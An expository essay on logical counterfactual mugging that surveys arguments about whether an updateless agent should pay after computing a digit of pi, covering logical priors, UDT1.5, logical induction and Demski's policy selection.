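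Nesov answered that the predictor is not trying to win and that its decision to run the game does not depend on the digit. This stipulation serves the same purpose as calling a coin "fair", but it is harder to picture, because tossing a coin after the terms are settled also stops the predictor from steering the result. With a digit, the agent has to know something about why the predictor chose that one.

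The predictor's reason for choosing the bet need not involve chance. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagined a predictor that rewards you if the ten-billionth digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and that picked those numbers because people have ten fingers. The reply was that if you could verify that explanation, you should treat the reward as having a probability of 0.3, even if the bet were on the tenth digit. With the usual stakes, paying would then be worth 0.3 × 10,000 − 0.7 × 100 = $2,930.

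How the number was chosen can also change the odds enough to reverse the verdict. In the example with the tower of 2s, the predictor asks for $10 if the first digit is even and offers $9 if it is odd. If the two were equally likely, paying would lose 50 cents on average. But the leading digits of such numbers tend to follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common than large ones, so the probability of an even first digit is only about 39 per cent. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* therefore recommends paying, which gains about $1.57 on average. A commenter added that the predictor might instead have chosen a digit of pi, so the agent should give some weight to evenly distributed digits. The commenter also thought it might be better to ask why the predictor used that tower, instead of what would have happened if the tower had begun with a different digit.

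## Should the agent still pay after it has computed the digit?

Suppose that the predictor uses one of the methods described so far, all of which give the reward to an agent that always pays. The reward depends on the digit being odd. An agent with no idea what the digit is gives this a prior probability of 1/2 and values paying at the usual $4,950. If the agent's prior already includes the fact that the digit is even, the reward outcome has probability 0, paying is worth −$100, and the agent refuses. Both agents are updateless, and they disagree only because one prior contains more mathematics than the other.

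Standard probability theory favours the second prior. The theory gives probability 1 to anything that follows from statements with probability 1, and the parity of every digit follows from the definition of pi. An agent whose prior obeys this rule will refuse to pay without having updated on anything. An agent will pay only if it starts with a logical prior, which leaves open some mathematical questions that already have definite answers, and keeps using that prior after working out the answers.

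Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* disagreed about whether such a prior is coherent. One held that nobody can consistently be certain of the axioms and give the millionth digit of pi a 50 per cent chance of being odd. Another replied that this is consistent with what a person knows before doing the calculation, and that learning a digit is like any other observation. The first commenter is right about the rules of probability, but breaking them in this way is often harmless, because a bookmaker can exploit someone's even odds on a digit only by computing the digit first.

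### The argument from design

The post's own argument for paying assumes only that the agent is willing to bet on digits. Suppose an artificial agent has to write a program that will face logical counterfactual mugging over the millionth digit of pi. The agent can't compute the digit, but the program will have enough computing power to do so, and its winnings will go to the agent. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked, so writing it amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 values the bet at $4,950 and accepts it.

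So the agent writes a program that pays. If the digit is even, the program will compute it, see that the reward was never possible and hand over $100 anyway, even if the fact is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. A program that decided for itself, using everything it knew, would refuse, so the agent has a reason not to write one. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the conflict using a "stupid" agent and a "smart" one. The stupid agent can't compute the digit and should pay, while the smart agent finds the answer as obvious as 1 = 1 and, it seems, should refuse. But a stupid agent that designs a smart one will want it to pay.

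This argument establishes what the designer wants, but it is less clear whether the program has any reason of its own to comply. One commenter on the 2012 post thought that logical priors are very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but that Wei Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow oneself. If an agent has computed the digit and does not share the wishes of an ignorant designer, this argument gives it no reason to pay.

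The argument also makes the verdict depend on the agent's history. A designer who knew the digit would write a program that refuses to pay, so two programs with the same abilities could give different answers because their designers had memorised different amounts of pi. Another commenter worried that this was arbitrary, and suggested looking for cases in which two updateless agents fail to coordinate only because someone fixed their priors at different times.

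On the other hand, the dependence on history weakens Dai's challenge about whether you would pay if 1 were even. Anyone who can write a program already knows that 1 is odd, so no designer would have wanted the program to pay in that case. A digit of pi is different because a designer might not know it.

Dai's problem, from which the post took its version, involves two agents. One cares only about the number of paperclips and the other only about the number of staples. The millionth digit of pi determines which of them controls a universe, and the one in control can make either 10¹⁰ of the objects it wants or 10²⁰ of the objects the other wants. Before either has computed the digit, both would welcome an agreement that the winner will make what the loser wants, since each would then expect half of 10²⁰ objects instead of half of 10¹⁰. Once the winner knows the digit, it would get 10¹⁰ more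 of the objects it wants by breaking the agreement.

A commenter thought the winner should honour the deal anyway, because many other universes presumably contain similar games. In about half of them the roles are reversed, so paperclip maximisers as a group gain if everyone cooperates. An evidential agent can use this argument even after computing the digit, if its choice is evidence about what the others choose. But the argument relies on those other games being real. In Nesov's puzzle the deal is unique, and paying benefits only an agent in a situation that mathematics rules out.

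### Whether there is any world with an odd digit

The main objection in the 2012 discussion is that an updateless agent that computes the digit learns that its prior never contained a world in which it could have won, because a digit of pi has the same parity in every possible world. In the original puzzle, by contrast, the prior covers a fixed collection of worlds, and the coin lands on the asking side in some and on the reward side in others. The agent learns from the request which sort of world it is in, but the collection doesn't change, so the agent can go on valuing all of it.

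The commenter who made this objection compared computing the digit to finding out what one's own utility function is. The commenter argued that UDT doesn't cover such a discovery, because its assumptions no longer hold, and that the right choice in this puzzle seemed to be "don't pay up". The commenter was less sure of the general rule, since an agent can work out at the outset how good a policy would look given either answer about the digit, and it isn't obvious how to balance the two assessments.

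Someone else saw no important difference between ignorance of an ordinary fact and ignorance of a mathematical one. Their example was an ordinary fact written on a piece of paper in a safe, where the combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. They argued that not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the answer. The objector replied that a box may be full in some possible worlds and empty in others, but working calculators give the same answer in all of them.

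That distinction is sound, but it helps only someone who can explain why the collection should contain the worlds it does. If a world belongs there because the agent could not rule it out when its prior was fixed, then the collection of an agent that didn't know the digit should include worlds where the digit is odd. If a world has to be really possible, the world where Nesov's coin lands the other way is excluded too, because the coin is deterministic and, given the past and the laws of physics, could not have landed differently. The objector therefore has to allow possible worlds that break a law of physics but not ones that break a law of arithmetic. One can defend this, since a world with a different coin result at least has a consistent description, but then the criterion for including a world is consistency rather than possibility as such.

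In the more recent discussion of *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a participant tries to do without impossible worlds. The participant argues that recognising a mathematical fact is an experience, and experiences can mislead. A calculation takes more than a moment, so an agent about to decide cannot check every step at once. As in Dai's suggestion, the agent might be a deluded copy inside the predictor's calculation, and it should pay if it gives this a probability above 1/101. The participant's example is the twentieth digit of pi, which the comment gives as 8. The twentieth decimal digit is actually 6, so the mistake illustrates the participant's point, although both digits are even.

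This is a sensible reason for a fallible agent to pay when the digit is hard to compute. But the argument from design requires an agent to pay even when it finds the answer as obvious as 1 = 1 and thinks the chance of a mistake is much less than 1 per cent, and this reason cannot justify paying in that case. The participant concedes that the idea might fail for an agent that can hold the whole calculation in its head.

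### Building a logical prior

An agent can keep its designer's ignorance only if the designer writes that ignorance down. The participants in the 2013 workshop wanted a probability distribution that covers theories the designer doesn't yet know to be inconsistent, such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and ordinary arithmetic plus "that digit is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but a reasoner that hasn't computed the digit can't tell which.

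The participants began with a method by Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano for choosing a consistent theory at random. It starts with no axioms and goes through all statements in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes a statement, the method moves on. Otherwise it randomly adds either the statement or its negation. Every theory produced this way is consistent, so once the theory includes arithmetic, it settles each digit of pi correctly. To allow for ignorance of the digits, the participants replaced consistency with local consistency, which requires only that a theory have no short proof of a contradiction.

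The method can then get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 100 steps, and a theory proves both a statement and its negation in 60 steps each. The shortest contradiction takes about 120 steps, so the theory passes the test. But adding either the statement or its negation produces a contradiction in about 60 steps, so neither can be added. The participants considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but could not see how to guarantee that the probabilities would converge, and abandoned the idea.

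Their second attempt defined the quality of a complete theory as the chance that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A statement's quality was the highest quality of any complete theory containing it. They had to give up the definition of "A implies B" based on this measure, because arithmetic keeps a quality of 1 whether one adds the claim that its axioms are consistent or the claim that they are not.

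The third attempt reuses the workshop's weighting of proofs by length. It draws valid proofs at random, favoring shorter ones, and uses those that show what utility would follow from a given choice. The theory need not be consistent. An inconsistent theory eventually proves everything, but if its contradictions take long proofs, they hardly affect the result. So one can put half the weight on the theory with an even digit and half on the theory with an odd digit, draw proofs from both, and estimate each choice's expected utility from a finite sample.

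In the even theory, a short proof shows that paying loses $100. In the odd theory, a fairly short proof shows that the predictor will expect payment and hand over $10,000. If the two theories count equally, paying gains an average of $4,950.

They may not count equally, though. The formula in the workshop notes first picks a theory, then picks a proof from it, and keeps the result only if the proof concerns the agent's choice. A theory in which the relevant proofs are longer therefore contributes less. Suppose that each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of selection, and that the shortest proof that paying wins $10,000 is seven symbols longer than the shortest proof that paying loses $100. Counting only those two proofs, the reward outcome gets a weight of 1/129, which is below the break-even weight of 1/101, so the agent refuses to pay. If the difference were six symbols, the weight would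 be 1/65 and the agent would pay. Proofs about the reward probably are longer, since they have to go through the prediction. To fix this, one can calculate the expected utility within each theory first and then average over the theories, which restores the probability of 1/2.

### Choosing a program instead of an answer

An agent with this prior has another fault. Suppose someone offers it a bet, with no prediction involved, in which it wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The agent uses its prior to compare accepting with declining, so it accepts without computing the digit, even if it could do so in a second. The fault is more serious if the agent would lose $10,000 on an even digit, because betting blind then has an expected value of zero, while computing first and betting only if the digit is odd has an expected value of $5,000.

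The workshop's solution, which borrows from an earlier proposal of Dai's called UDT2, is to have the agent choose a program to run instead of an answer to give. The notes call the result UDT1.5. It uses the same prior, but the options now include programs that compute the digit before answering:

| Program | Straight bet | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Say no | $0 | $0 |
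| Compute the digit and say yes only if it is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

In the straight bet, the third program wins $10,000 when the digit is odd and avoids the $100 loss when it is even, so it is the best choice as long as the computation costs less than $50. In the mugging, it earns nothing. The predictor asks for payment only when the digit is even, so the program refuses, and when the digit is odd, the predictor works out that the program would have refused. A predictor that didn't alter the program's arithmetic would reach a different conclusion. The agent therefore runs the third program for the bookmaker and the first for the predictor. It can compute the digit to win a bet and still pay the predictor a minute later, even though it remembers the answer.

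The figures in the last row also depend on short proofs. In the theory that assumes the digit is even, a short proof shows that a correct routine returns "even" and that the program therefore outputs "no". If the digit is really odd, the same theory also contains a much longer proof, which traces every step of the routine to show that it returns "odd", contradicting the first proof. The agent remains ignorant of the digit only while such longer proofs are long enough to ignore.

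Choosing programs is harder when the agent is uncertain about mathematics than when it is uncertain about a coin. With a coin, the agent knows as much mathematics at the start as it ever will, and its later selves can follow its policy without thinking. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* points out that an agent that also learns mathematics starts out too small to contain a response to every theorem it might discover, so it has to choose a complicated program and hand control to something more capable than itself that it does not understand. The post compares this with a person directing an artificial agent more powerful than they are. Picking between the three programs in the table is easy because the puzzle supplies them and each has an obvious score. The choice is much harder for an agent that has to find its own programs for problems it can barely describe.

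### Beliefs with a date

The workshop prior starts from theories that someone has to pick by hand. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that obtains the uncertainty from a process of reasoning instead. The algorithm gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities over time. The probabilities are like prices in a market where each statement is a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The statement's probability on day n is the share's price that day. The traders are programs, and the prices are acceptable if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

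Suppose nobody can yet compute some distant digits of pi or find any usable pattern in them. If the market kept pricing "this digit is odd" far from 50 cents, a trader who noticed that half of the earlier digits were odd could profit. The price therefore tends towards 50 cents, then moves to $1 or $0 once the market can compute the digit. Each day's prices form a prior that contains a little more mathematics than the previous day's, so an agent that wants a logical prior can choose a day and use its prices.

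Using today's prices gives the wrong result for anyone who wants the agent to pay. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this with an agent that knows a random bit and a much more powerful predictor that doesn't know the bit. The agent may take 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward R, provided that the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. Compared with always taking 10, taking 5 on a 0 loses 5 half the time and wins R the other half, an average gain of (R − 5)/2. But an agent that sees a 0 and decides using its current beliefs takes the 10, because it knows it can't get the reward.

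Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that when the agent meets problem n, it should choose a policy using the prices of a much earlier day, f(n). The policy is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and returns an action, so the agent can still use all the information in the later prices. Judged by the early prices, the best program for a straight bet looks up the digit, and the best program for the mugging pays regardless. This is close to UDT1.5. When Christiano asked how it differed from UDT2, Demski answered that his version can be defined precisely and that f determines how updateless it is.

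The method is evidential because it estimates each policy's utility conditional on the agent's adopting it. Demski suggests that such conditioning may be all an agent has to work with. Someone outside a decision problem can imagine substituting one agent for another, but an agent inside it sees only the actual situation. Using the market's estimates from an earlier day restores most of the outsider's view, because those estimates still leave the agent's action uncertain.

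Demski finds that the agent comes to pay in logical counterfactual mugging as long as the digit is too hard for the market of day f(n) to compute. Suppose the market first computes the digit on day 1,000. An agent that chooses its policy using the prices of day 900 gives the reward outcome a probability of about 1/2 and pays, while one that uses the prices of day 1,100 refuses.

An agent that wanted to pay even on easy digits could use prices from an earlier day, but the earliest prices are unreliable. On day 10, the market might price "the digit is odd" at half a cent for no good reason. That is below the threshold of 1/101, so the agent would refuse to pay because it knew too little. It would also choose foolish policies for every other problem it met. Demski accepts that choosing f involves a trade-off, since an agent that pays on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.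 He has no rule for choosing f and calls the whole method a "dirty trick". Another commenter proposed that the agent look for muggings at the very beginning and immediately decide how to respond. Demski replied that the market's first prices would be too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging.

The agent also has a reason to choose early that is unrelated to staying uncertain about the digit. In a comment on Chris Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), Jessica Taylor explained that an agent which is updateless about logic commits early so that even predictors with little computing power will know what it will do. Demski gives the example of a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent could work out what the predictor had done and then take both boxes. If it instead selects its policy using prices that the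 predictor can also compute, it chooses to take one box, the predictor foresees this, and the agent gets the million.

So f(n) has to be a day after the market's beliefs become sensible, but before the market learns the digit and before the predictor's computing power runs out. Such a day may not exist. Demski argues that no choice of f(n) works in a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as an experiment, and the agent eventually finds a proof that persuades it never to cross except as an experiment. Choosing an earlier day only delays this. Christiano doubted the proof, and Demski, who had not checked it in detail, agreed that it needed more work.

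Withholding all theorems from the market, instead of choosing an early date, would not keep it uncertain about the digit. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a construction of this sort and explains that it confuses two kinds of uncertainty. The agent remains uncertain about which mathematical theory it is in, but not about the results of computations, because the traders are programs and some of them will compute digits of pi whether or not anyone supplies the axioms.

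*Doubts about Updatelessness* proposes a different test, which replaces the question of when to stop learning with the question of which facts to learn. Suppose an auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75 per cent of the time. The predictor asks for $1 if the second bit is 0, and gives the agent $2 if it is 1 and the agent would have paid. The agent may look at the auxiliary bit first. Always paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. Paying only when the auxiliary bit is 1 is worth

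0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625,

so the agent should look.

This calculation assumes that when the predictor imagines a different second bit, it keeps the auxiliary bit unchanged. If it instead imagines both bits as 0, an agent that refuses on an auxiliary 0 never gets the reward and loses 12.5 cents on average. The essay concludes that an agent should choose a policy only after learning everything the predictor holds fixed when it imagines the alternative. It takes this as a sign that logical updatelessness has more to do with influencing the computation a predictor runs than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

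That seems a better guide than a date, because it explains why an agent can safely know almost all of mathematics and still pay. Its weakness is that the agent has to know what the predictor will keep fixed. For a digit of pi, this depends on how the predictor evaluates a false mathematical supposition, and there may be no principled way to do that.

### The cost of knowing the digit

Richard Ngo asked Demski why the agent could not go back twice, using the prices of day f(f(n)) to decide how to use those of day f(n). Martín Soto replied on the same page that extra layers give more protection against learning something harmful but let a very early market make more silly decisions. He thinks no general method can avoid this tradeoff, because an early market is chaotic from having learned too little, while an agent that learns too much gains the knowledge it hoped to do without. An agent can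 know exactly which facts to learn only if it has already thought about them, and therefore learned them, or if it was lucky in its prior.

Soto argues more broadly that learning any fact affects an agent in two ways. Knowing a digit of pi improves any decision in which the digit matters. But if the agent lets all its later decisions depend on the digit, its possible selves who find the digit even stop cooperating with those who find it odd, because each cares only about the case it is in, and the $4,950 that their cooperation was worth is lost.

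His example of a decision that benefits from knowing the digit is a quiz show whose host asks for its parity. Suppose a right answer wins X dollars, and the agent expects to meet both the host and the predictor. Under a prior that gives each parity a probability of 1/2, three ways of handling the digit compare as follows:

| What the agent does | Mugging | Quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never computes the digit | $4,950 | X/2 | 4,950 + X/2 |
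| Computes it and lets every decision depend on it | $0 | X | X |
| Uses it for the quiz and ignores it for the mugging | $4,950 | X | 4,950 + X |

An agent restricted to the first two options should stay ignorant unless the quiz prize is above $9,900. The third option is better than either, and any agent that chooses programs can take it.

One reader therefore objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it reacts to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so the information can't damage its cooperation with its other possible selves. Soto agreed that an updateless agent doesn't need to fear facts, and said he had exaggerated the danger for effect. He is concerned about which actions the agent should allow to depend on a given fact. Someone has to decide this in advance, using the prior, and may decide wrongly.

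Another reader suggested that software could always fall back on what it would have done without the information, so that information would never make it worse off. Soto replied that the agent still needs a rule for when to fall back. If the rule uses everything the agent now knows, the agent is updating after all and the cooperation is lost. If it doesn't, the agent's decision still depends on the prior.

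The objectors are right about the table, where the agent foresees both encounters and knows what each will reward. Soto's argument applies to encounters that the early agent did not foresee or described badly, for which nobody can fill in the third row beforehand. How much this matters depends on how often an agent meets problems in which taking a true fact into account does harm, and Soto grants that for particular priors such problems might be rare or easy to recognise. Demski replied to Ngo by looking at which facts people think an agent should be updateless about, since there are risks on both sides. An agent may hand control to beings that we don't believe exist if it learns too little before choosing its policy, but if it learns too much it may miss the chance to cooperate with beings that do exist.
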